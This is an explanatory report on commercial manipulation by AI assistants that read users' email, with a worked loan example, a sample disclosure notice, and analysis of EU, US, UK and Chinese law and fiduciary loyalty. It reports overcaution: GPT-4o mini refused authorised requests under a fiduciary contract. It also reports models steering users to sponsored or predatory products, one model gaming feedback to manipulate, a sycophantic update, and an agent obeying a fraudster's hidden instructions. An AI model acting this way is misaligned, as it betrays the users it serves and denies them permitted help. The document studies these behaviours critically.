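The title attributes too much of the effect to the table, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. That rule alone reduced the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, and the researchers didn't test a table without the rule. The distinction between the rule and the table matters when the lowest price isn't the main concern. If Joan asked for the cheapest travel insurance, she might get a policy that doesn't cover cancellation when a relative falls ill.

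The user's message also listed the flights, so the model couldn't hide any of them. A table from Joan's assistant would contain only the options the assistant had found and decided to include. The table could look thorough and still omit every insurer that hadn't paid.

Users shouldn't have to rely on this trick. They would have to know it and remember to use it when they had no reason for suspicion. The people who most need protection may be the least likely to use it. Maier and colleagues argue that someone in distress is in no position to shop around. When an invented user described financial distress, the two OpenAI models brought up a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts include any mention of a lender, but a manual check suggested that few were warnings. The researchers didn't try the table on these requests.

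The models also adjusted their advice to the user's wealth. When the site's commission was 1%, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of users with $200,000. A richer traveller can afford the more expensive ticket, but has little reason to pay double for a comparable flight. An assistant with access to a user's bank emails could infer their wealth without being told.

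Providers could make the comparison automatic by having the assistant list the main alternatives, with the full cost of each, before making any recommendation that earns the provider money. The list would include those that earn the provider nothing. This specific requirement may work better than a general instruction to be fair. Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt to serve only the customer reduced its sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table and the cheapest flight reduced them to zero.

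### A notice for Joan's loan offer

Suppose Joan's assistant shows her the high-interest loan an hour after her bank's refusal. A notice covering payment, data, instructions and omissions might look like this:

> **Paid offer.** This lender pays us if you take out a loan.
>
> You are seeing it now because your bank emailed you today to decline your application for £9,000.
>
> We have told this assistant to encourage you to apply.
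>
> If you borrow £600, you will repay £750. We have not checked whether a credit union would charge less, because credit unions do not pay us.
>
> *See the email · See the full instructions · Compare other options · Stop using my finances for offers*

It leaves out that the assistant is an AI, since Joan knows. The evidence for the rest is uneven:

| Part of the notice | Closest evidence | Likely effect on Joan |
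|---|---|---|
| The lender pays | "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment | Small, perhaps none |
| The bank's email triggered the offer | Pop-ups on tailored advertisements | Unknown; the pop-ups failed but were much vaguer |
| The assistant has instructions to encourage her | The card in the policy experiment | Possibly large |
| The total cost, and the missing credit unions | The request for a flight table, which changed the models' answers rather than people's choices | Unknown, but it gives her something to act on |

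The line about instructions has the best evidence behind it. If a separate ad system had chosen the loan, the line would need different wording, such as "Our system picks offers that people in your position tend to accept." That wording would be honest, but no experiment has tested it. The line about the bank's email would show anyone looking at Joan's screen that the bank had turned her down. A button marked "Why am I seeing this?" would keep the reason private, but she might never press it.

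Even if the notice worked as well as the card did, it would leave about half of the assistant's influence in place, and Joan would still need money this week. The comparison button might lead her to a cheaper loan, but the notice can't replace a rule against using her hardship to choose offers.

The notice might do more good by deterring the provider than by informing Joan. A provider that had to write "because your bank emailed you today to decline your application" above a loan offer would have to consider how customers, journalists and regulators would react, and might decide not to show the offer at all. Participants in the policy experiment wanted stronger penalties for a campaign once they had read its instructions.

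## What does the law already forbid or require?

The EU comes closest to a general ban on manipulation by AI. Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited several practices outright since February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) with exploiting vulnerable people. Other laws govern the data, the sale or the provider's promises, and some of them would apply to Joan's loan offer more easily than the AI Act would.

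### The loan offer under Article 5

An hour after Joan's bank turns her down, her assistant offers her a high-interest loan without mentioning what triggered the offer. She would borrow £600 and repay £750. Suppose for now that EU law applies to the loan, even though Joan banks in pounds.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions are met. A company must market or use an AI system, the system must use a certain kind of technique, the technique must distort someone's behaviour, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely to. The provider clearly meets the first condition. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets the other three, though only the courts can settle their meaning.

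The technique has to be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, but the Act doesn't define these terms. The guidelines describe a manipulative technique as one that is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. In one of their examples, a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, which the Commission regards as manipulation. The loan case is very similar, since the assistant uses emails to time its offer just after a refusal.

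The guidelines also take a position on two of the philosophical disputes about manipulation. A system can be manipulative even if no human intended it to be, because it may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, as the model in the therapy simulation did. Incidental manipulation escapes the ban only if the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm. The influence also doesn't have to be hidden, because the ban covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

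Distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. The guidelines say that an informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks, and how the AI system might be affecting one's behaviour. Joan knows the price of the loan but not why it appeared or whether a credit union would charge less. Authorities normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but they may consider the individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This helps Joan, because the average user might ignore an offer that she finds hard to refuse this week. Authorities have to prove only that the offer was likely to change her mind, not that it did. Comparing the assistant's answers with and without the refusal email could provide that evidence.

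Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. Financial loss counts, and the guidelines tell authorities to weigh its severity, context, scale and duration, and how vulnerable the person is. Paying £150 for a £600 loan probably isn't enough if Joan can repay on time. If she can't, and takes out the same kind of loan twice more to cover the debt, she will owe

600 × 1.25³ ≈ £1,172

or nearly twice what she borrowed. A provider that could have foreseen this and did nothing to prevent it would be in a much weaker position.

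Article 5(1)(b) drops the requirement to show an impaired ability to decide, but it protects fewer people. It applies only if the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". One example in the guidelines, again close to the loan, is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial straits. Even temporary over-indebtedness can count. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a). On the same reasoning, Joan's fear for her father wouldn't count, but her debts might. A single refused application doesn't show that someone is over-indebted, but overdue bills and a pawnbroker's receipt in the same inbox would make a stronger case.

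An advertising system trained on clicks might single out poor people even if nobody designed it to. The guidelines don't automatically treat accidental bias as exploitation, but they do if the provider knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against such people and that serious harm is likely, and fails to correct it. This gives providers an incentive not to run the test with paired inboxes, because the test would give them that knowledge and they could no longer plead ignorance.

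On these facts the loan offer would probably escape both prohibitions, unless Joan is already deep in debt or the terms are ruinous.

### Article 50 and its dates

Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Joan's assistant may well fall within this exception. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

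In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the main duties in Article 50 still took effect on 2 August, as the DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy, confirms. Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but the amendment gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, but it did not change the Act's wording on manipulation.

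Article 50 also requires businesses that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, as the European Commission explains. This is of limited use to Joan because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data. The rule would cover a headset that inferred from her heart rate that she was frightened, but not an assistant that worked this out from her emails.

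The EU requires much more of political advertisers. Regulation 2024/900 makes them name the sponsor and explain their targeting. They may target people online only with explicit consent given specifically for political advertising, and only with data collected from the person concerned, so they couldn't use an email from Joan's brother to target her. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern chatbots. It also has no equivalent for loans or insurance.

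### May the provider use the email at all?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the provider needs a legal basis for each use of Joan's email, whether or not the use harms her. Purpose limitation also bars it from reusing the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Under Article 6(4), the factors for judging compatibility include the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the company collected the data, the data's sensitivity and the likely consequences for the person. Joan connected her inbox to get help with things like her trip, and finding the hotel booking serves that purpose. Choosing a loan advertisement has little to do with that purpose, uses a confidential message from her bank and could leave her in debt, so it would probably be incompatible.

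The provider could ask for her consent instead. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Under the GDPR's recitals, consent is presumed not to be free if people can't agree separately to different uses where that would be appropriate. A single switch for both personalised answers and personalised ads, like the one Google introduced in October, would therefore be hard to defend. But a large platform can't easily do without consent either. The Commission's guidelines cite a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta's commercial interests couldn't justify advertising based on extensive data about what users did outside its social network.

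Article 9 gives some data stronger protection. It forbids processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Data that only allows someone to infer these things can also be covered. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation, so the name itself fell under Article 9. By the same logic, a note that Joan may carry a family risk of disease would be health data even if no email mentioned the risk. A note that she is desperate for money may be worth more to a lender than anything Article 9 covers, but it gets only the ordinary protection because debt isn't on the list.

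**Joan's brother and father** never agreed to the provider's use of their data. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so Joan can keep her brother's message and ask an assistant about it. The exemption doesn't cover the provider, and Joan can't consent for her relatives. For most of the brother's data, the provider would have to show that its legitimate interests outweigh his. It might be able to show this when the assistant warns Joan about a clash of dates, but is unlikely to when the assistant selects an advertisement.

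Information about the father's illness is a harder case, because Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests and none of its exceptions obviously fits. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an assistant from reading a lot of ordinary family email. Regulators may want to interpret it more loosely for assistance that Joan has asked for, but they have no such reason to do so for advertising.

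Both men have rights of their own, including the right to stop the use of their data for direct marketing. The provider must normally tell people when it obtains their data from someone else, unless contacting them would take disproportionate effort. If it relies on that exception, the brother may never learn that it has his data, and so may not know to object.

The EU may change some of these rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

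The Digital Markets Act adds a limit for the largest companies. Article 5(2) forbids designated "gatekeepers" to combine personal data from one of their core platform services with data from their other services unless the user consents. If the user refuses, the company can't ask again for the same purpose within a year. The rule covers combining data from Google Search, which is a designated service, with data from Gmail, which isn't. In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this provision for making users choose between letting it combine their data for advertising and paying for a subscription. However, the rule depends on which companies and services are designated, and Hogan Lovells points out that the Act doesn't clearly categorise AI agents.

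### Consumer law and its proposed replacement

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids misleading or aggressive treatment of consumers if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no threshold of significant harm.

Article 9(c) of the directive fits the loan offer better than anything in the AI Act. Authorities judging whether a practice is aggressive consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Joan's refusal and her father's illness might together be grave enough. The provider could reply that it didn't know about either, because only software read her emails. That reply seems weak if the provider designed the software to respond to such events, and stronger if the software learned to do so by itself.

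The hidden sponsor is a much simpler case, because the directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes selling a higher place in search results without clearly disclosing the payment. A list of insurers that an assistant produces on request would presumably count as search results, and it wouldn't matter that the sponsor's policy suits Joan. The directive would cover the frightening health warning only if the warning promoted something for sale, such as a paid test. The accuracy of "triples your risk" would then be no defence, because the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can still mislead through its presentation.

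On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would turn the directive's contents into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add rules on manipulative design, personalisation and addictive features. The proposal isn't law, and the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. After adoption, companies would have 12 months to comply.

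*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the proposed EU law of the same name, whose Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by consumer or data protection law. Article 12 would ban advertising that profiles people using the GDPR's sensitive categories, or that profiles anyone the trader is reasonably certain is a minor. For widespread cross-border infringements, the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

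Article 12 omits the rule most relevant to Joan, a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included that ban. Since debt isn't a sensitive category, an advertiser could still target people based on it under Article 12.

The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text adds a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is less satisfied. She argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that financial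 pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch. The new wording would help Joan in the week of her father's treatment, but it might not help the many more people who are merely tired and short of money.

Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects that the proposal leaves users to protect themselves. The proposal recognises that some features, including certain interactions with AI, can encourage compulsive use, but it mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. The Commission considered but rejected having such features off by default, partly out of concern for business models. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in.

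Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, describes proposed rules for software that can make contracts for consumers. Users would choose at the outset whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds, or none. The approval could depend on a maximum price, for example. The proposal also includes a duty to give users information, intended to prevent such systems from becoming "double agents" that serve someone else. These rules would matter if Joan's assistant could buy the insurance itself, but they probably wouldn't apply if it could only recommend a policy.

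### The United States

American federal law has no equivalent of Article 5. The main general tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

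The hidden sponsor is a straightforward case of deception, since most people would want to know that the insurer had paid. FTC staff wrote in 2023 that people should know if an AI's answer steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship. The loan offer is a harder case, because its terms are accurate and a provider could argue that Joan was free to refuse. Another federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids "abusive" practices by companies that offer consumer financial products. These include taking unreasonable advantage of someone's inability to protect her interests, or of her reasonable reliance on the company to act for her. This fits Joan's complaint much better, but an assistant's provider might not count as a company that offers consumer financial products.

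In 2004, the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics, for renting out customers' data after promising not to. The company had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it already held, which the FTC alleged was unfair. In February 2024, the agency warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to use more data could be unfair or deceptive. By the reasoning in Gateway Learning, people who connected Gmail before Google's October 2026 change have the strongest complaint about it. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, so an early case might end only in an order to behave differently.

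California's privacy law gives residents more specific rights. It treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information. It also classes the contents of email and text messages as sensitive, unless the business was the intended recipient. People can limit how companies use sensitive information. A company's use of data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it collected the data for, or to another compatible purpose. Agreement obtained through dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure people, doesn't count as consent. These rules would protect Joan in several ways, but the right to limit use applies only after she invokes it.

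State chatbot laws mostly deal with disclosure and safety. Since 2019, California has forbidden the use of undisclosed bots to deceive people into a purchase or a vote. Since January 2026, it has also required operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Texas forbids AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

Utah has gone further, though only for mental health chatbots. Under a 2025 law, such a chatbot can't advertise a product in a conversation without labelling the advertisement and disclosing any business relationship. With narrow exceptions, its supplier also can't use what the user has typed to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. Joan would need this second rule when she tells her assistant about the loan refusal herself, but the law probably doesn't cover a general-purpose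 assistant, even when she uses it much as she would use a therapist.

### Cases about assistants

Most cases about assistants and personal data have concerned collection and retention. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings and failed to delete data when parents asked. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that Siri had recorded private conversations after activating by accident. Some plaintiffs said they had seen advertisements for things they had only talked about. Apple denied wrongdoing, and the settlement left the claim about advertisements unresolved.

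*Thele v. Google*, a lawsuit filed in California in November 2025, alleges that Google turned on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' consent, giving it access to their private communications. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the company lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data.

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their chatbots make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. It did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. None of these cases establishes when it becomes unlawful for an assistant to use personal facts to influence its user.

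### Britain and China

As a British consumer, Joan would have one advantage over her EU counterpart. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 recognises that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable, even if those circumstances are not especially grave. The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce the Act directly, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In March 2026, it told businesses that they are as responsible for their AI agents' actions as for their employees' actions.

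The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. It stressed that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. The risks it identified included defining the purposes for using data too broadly, making unintended inferences about sensitive subjects, and concentrating personal information in assistants. The report set out early thinking and created no new duties, but British data protection law, which still closely resembles the GDPR, already applies to all three risks.

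China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms deal more directly with the effect on users. They forbid companies to design models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Users must also be able to switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and to select or delete the labels used to make them. If Joan could delete a label such as "short of money", the lender's offer might never reach her. The provisions don't define excessive spending, so the regulator has a lot of discretion over what counts.

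### The four cases and what falls between the laws

These verdicts apply the laws to the invented cases, and no court has ruled on anything quite like them.

| Case | EU AI Act, Article 5 | GDPR | EU consumer law now | US FTC Act, Section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant near the hotel | Allowed | Allowed, if she chose to connect her inbox | Allowed | Allowed |
| Loan offer after the refusal | Banned only if the harm is significant | Probably unlawful without specific consent | Possibly aggressive | Uncertain; deceptive if it breaks a privacy promise |
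| Frightening health warning | Probably allowed, if the test helps her | Needs explicit consent if it uses health data | Possibly misleading, if it promotes a paid test | Possibly deceptive, if it promotes a paid test |
| Hidden sponsor | Allowed, since the policy suits her | No breach, unless her data shaped the choice | Banned | Deceptive |

The sponsor is the easiest to stop, because consumer law treats concealing the payment as wrong in itself. The loan offer could harm Joan the most, but whether it is legal under three of the four laws depends on how a court would weigh the facts. Her specific consent would satisfy the fourth, and she might have given it months before the refusal arrived.

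Another gap is that EU law protects consumers from manipulative design but gives no equivalent protection to the agents that act for them, as the think tank CERRE points out in *Agentic AI and consumer protection*. The fraudster who hides instructions in a fake hotel newsletter is breaking other laws, but if the assistant obeys and pays him, existing rules give little guidance on whether Joan, the provider or the trader should bear the loss.

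The largest gap in the law is influence that is mild, widespread and lawful in each instance. Suppose a provider labels its paid suggestions, gets separate consent to use email for them, and steers 10 million people a year towards products that cost £4 more than equally good ones. Together they lose £40 million. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the number of people affected helps to determine whether harm is significant, but the effect on each person must still be "material and significant", and a £4 loss is too small to qualify. The consent would probably satisfy the GDPR and the label would probably satisfy consumer law, even though labels did little to protect the book shoppers.

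American law deals better with small losses, because under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury. The provider would answer that users could reasonably have avoided a suggestion marked as paid. To defeat that argument, the FTC would need evidence that people can't in practice resist such suggestions, and the provider holds most of the relevant data.

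Influence on people's opinions is even harder for the law to address, because there may be no loss to measure. If a provider used its assistant to argue quietly for a policy it favoured, as the researchers' chatbot did for eight weeks, there would be no sale and no paying sponsor. The GDPR would restrict the use of any record of users' political views, but an assistant that made the same case to everyone wouldn't need such a record.

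## Should an assistant owe its user a duty of loyalty?

Some lawyers think the providers of AI assistants should be fiduciaries, which means they would owe their users a duty of loyalty. This is a legal obligation to act in another person's interest rather than one's own. Solicitors already owe it to their clients, and a solicitor who pocketed a secret £4 commission on one client's insurance would be in breach. But a provider that steers 10 million people towards products costing £4 too much may break no law on manipulation, because each of them loses so little.

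### The argument from doctors and lawyers

The argument has three steps:

1. Doctors and lawyers owe special duties because their clients tell them secrets, depend on their expertise and can't check the advice.
2. People who connect their personal data to an assistant are in a similar position.
3. The company that runs the assistant should therefore owe them similar duties.

The American law professor Jack Balkin made this case for online companies in general. His *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) presents the "information fiduciary" as a way to protect privacy without violating the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) bases the duty on people's dependence on companies that use their data to predict and control what they do. Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) argues that nobody had adequately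 explained what loyalty would require, and tries to do so.

In *AI loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied the idea to assistants when the main examples were Siri and Alexa. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts the user first. They suggest that software could be more loyal than a human professional because it has no salary or pride to protect, though the company that trains it has its own interests.

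A fiduciary duty requires more than power over another person. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that employers have great power over their staff without being their fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the other person's interest, and that person must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Lange finds an implied undertaking in the way assistants present themselves as attentive to their users. In his view, a general-purpose assistant meets the test once someone has used it for months and trusted it with personal information.

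The second step fits Joan well. Her assistant has her bank's refusal and her brother's message, and she can't see which insurers it passed over. She is worse off than a patient in one respect, because the assistant's provider can rewrite the terms of the relationship partway through, which a doctor can't do during treatment.

Providers' contracts undermine the third step. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty, even to paying subscribers. Lange argues that the law can recognise an undertaking even if the contract denies it. But in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) doubt that American courts will impose the duty on their own, because traditional agency law expects the client to control the agent's actions directly.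 If they are right, imposing the duty will require a statute.

### What loyalty would require

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of disloyalty. A user wants an item for less than $500, and the assistant finds it at $450 and at $425. It buys the $450 one because its provider has a deal with the seller, and the user never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

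The duty can also be broken without anyone losing money. Lange draws an analogy with a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she profits. The trustee is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the conflict makes her judgement unreliable. By the same reasoning, an insurer's hidden payment to Joan's provider would be wrong even though the policy suits her. No one would have to prove significant harm, which the EU's AI Act requires.

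Lange borrows an order of remedies for such conflicts from fiduciary law: eliminate the conflict if possible, otherwise neutralise it, and if neither works, stop the activity. Suppose a lender pays Joan's provider £45 for each loan. The provider could eliminate the conflict by refusing the money. It could try to neutralise the conflict by hiding from the model which lenders pay and never rewarding accepted loans in training. If tests still showed the paying lender rising in the list, the assistant would have to stop recommending loans.

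Confidential information needs a separate rule because a provider can misuse it without taking a commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues would let providers use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use. They compare misuse of this data to a lawyer trading shares on a client's information, which is a breach even if the client is not harmed. Joan's assistant could use the fact that the bank refused her when helping her budget, but not to pick her out for a lender.

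Companies would have to disclose any remaining conflict of interest, including referral fees and revenue sharing. Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone would help much, since companies could bury it in terms and conditions that nobody reads.

Lange distinguishes training on measures of real benefit to users, which creates no conflict, from training on measures of satisfaction or retention. Relying on satisfaction is at first a failure of care, the duty to exercise competent and informed judgement. It becomes disloyal if the provider knows the measure is misleading but doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. On this account, the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 looks like carelessness, since OpenAI withdrew it, but keeping it because people were coming back more often would have been disloyal.

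Care can also conflict with privacy. Lange wants providers to monitor their users as a group for harms that build up over months, such as growing dependence on the assistant, which users could not easily notice themselves. He acknowledges that this gives providers more power over users. Such monitoring would also be difficult to combine with sealed servers that keep the provider from reading conversations.

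### Loyalty to Joan and harm to others

Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A man has accidentally booked two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with the secretary-general. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant should give other people the weight its user would give them, but never less than a required minimum. The minimum is essential because some users would give other people no weight.

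Conflicts between two users of the same assistant are likely. Suppose Joan and her brother disagree about who should pay for their father's care, and each asks the assistant for advice. The assistant can see from their inboxes that Joan is short of money and that her brother has just received a bonus. If it told Joan about the bonus, it would help her but betray her brother.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a duty of impartiality that applies to trusts and company directors. Those bound by it may treat people unequally, but they must not let self-interest or favouritism affect how they balance people's interests. This duty would stop the provider from siding with whichever user pays for a subscription, but it wouldn't settle what to do with the bonus. The obvious answer is to keep the two users' accounts strictly separate, even when combining them would produce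 better advice for one user.

### When Joan's wish isn't in her interest

Joan tells her assistant, "Get me £600 to visit my father. I don't want to lose Bergen." Her hotel in Bergen will refund £480 if she cancels by midnight. A credit union would lend her the £600 for £40 in interest. A high-interest lender would charge her £150 and pay the assistant's provider £45.

| Option | What favours it | Cost to Joan | Provider earns |
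|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow from the credit union and keep both trips | What she asked for | £40 in interest | Nothing |
| Cancel Bergen and use the refund | Probably her long-term interest | She loses the weekend and still has to find £120 | Nothing |
| Borrow from the high-interest lender | The provider's revenue | £150 in interest | £45 |

A duty of loyalty clearly rules out recommending the third option to earn the £45. If the credit union took a fortnight to pay out, a loyal adviser might still mention the lender as the only way to get there in time, but the provider would have to give up the commission.

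The choice between the other two is harder. An assistant that quietly cancelled the hotel would be putting its own idea of a good life ahead of Joan's, based only on her emails. Perhaps she needs that weekend more than she needs the £480. The assistant should tell her once that she can cancel for free until midnight, without trying to make her feel guilty about her father, and then arrange the loan she asked for. If she were about to sign something ruinous, it should object more strongly and ask her to confirm, but the decision would still be hers.

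A statute could easily get this wrong. A June 2026 draft of the American AI AGENT Act would forbid an agent from causing its user reasonably foreseeable harm or acting against her directions. If £40 of avoidable interest counted as harm, the assistant couldn't obey Joan without breaking the first rule. A cautious provider might respond by making its assistant refuse too often. Greenwood saw signs of excessive refusal when he tested GPT-4o mini under a contract that made it a fiduciary. It sometimes declined requests that the user had authorised, citing concerns that nothing in the scenario justified.

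### Khan and Pozen's objections

The best-known attack on Balkin's proposal comes from the legal scholars Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen. In *Symposium*, they summarise their case, using Facebook as the main example. They argue that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders.

Tuch (2020) replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that Delaware company law, which governed Facebook, requires directors to keep the company within the law. Directors who knowingly make it break its obligations can be personally liable, even if profits rise. Asset managers have long owed duties to clients while their directors answered to shareholders.

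Tuch's argument is stronger. In an interview with Fitch, Pozen himself quoted a Delaware court's view that directors must put stockholders first "within the limits of [their] legal discretion". A statutory duty to users would be one of those limits. Pozen's point still holds where the duty is vague, because directors then have a choice and will tend to favour shareholders.

Vagueness is a serious objection, and Tuch accepts that supporters need to be more specific. Richards and Hartzog suggest using loyalty to create rebuttable presumptions, under which the law treats certain conduct as disloyal unless the company shows otherwise. For example, a regulator could presume disloyalty whenever an assistant's ranking of lenders changes with the commission they pay. The provider, which already holds the relevant evidence, would then have to produce it.

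Khan and Pozen also object that Facebook gives users access to a network rather than expert advice, and doesn't need their secrets to provide it. This objection hardly applies to Joan's assistant, which advises her individually and can't find her hotel without reading the booking. It still applies to any data the provider collects only to sell advertising.

Their argument about money depends on who pays for the assistant. As long as advertisers are a company's only paying customers, it has little reason to put users first. This objection applies to a free assistant funded by advertising, which is probably the kind Joan uses. It applies much less to a paid assistant without ads, although the provider may still earn commissions and will want subscribers to stay.

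The objection that has held up best is that a duty of loyalty could make a bad business model look respectable. In 2016, Balkin and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed a "grand bargain" in which companies could volunteer to become fiduciaries and federal law would override many state privacy laws. Pozen told Fitch that this was a bad deal for the public, and that Mark Zuckerberg's interest in the idea should worry anyone hoping to break up Facebook. The same could happen with assistants. Aguirre and colleagues count it as an advantage that people will share more with an assistant they trust, but if the assistant is loyal in name only, people will have revealed more secrets without getting the loyalty they were promised.

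### Bills, contracts and tests

The AI AGENT Act is the most direct attempt to write loyalty to users into American law. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It would require large online platforms to accept agents that their users choose, and the agents' providers to register with the FTC.

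The June draft of the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would ban the use of people's data for advertising, profiling or any other secondary commercial purpose. Its duties could not be waived by contract or consent, which makes it stricter than the Stanford proposal, which lets users consent to other uses. When setting fines, the FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation, so steering 10 million people by £4 each would count as 10 million violations.

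The draft forbids conduct that benefits the "custodial user agent" at the user's expense, but it defines that agent as software, and a lender's £45 benefits the company behind the software. A court might read the clause to cover the company, but Congress could name the provider explicitly. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent misinterprets an instruction or follows a fraudster's hidden text.

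Pozen accepted that fiduciary duties and reforms to increase competition could be combined in theory, but he doubted that they could be in practice. Warner's bill tries to combine them, and its progress through Congress will test his doubt better than its introduction did.

Contracts could create a similar duty without new legislation from Congress. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes a joint project with the American consumer group Consumer Reports to build agents that act in their users' best interests. For the project, Greenwood wrote both a model contract that sets out a provider's duties and a file where users record spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI attended the project's second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*.

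He also published 47 test scenarios. GPT-4o mini, working under the contract, satisfied an automated judge in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. It also passed every applicable test of whether a seller's payment influenced its decision, but there were only three. The results show that loyalty can be made testable, but they provide very little evidence of how a current assistant would treat Joan.

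Some companies already accept such duties voluntarily. Greenwood points out that companies that supply software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise clients might lose the legal protection for what they tell their lawyers. Consumer services have had less reason to agree, and Greenwood notes that even Consumer Reports' user agreement denies any fiduciary relationship with its users.

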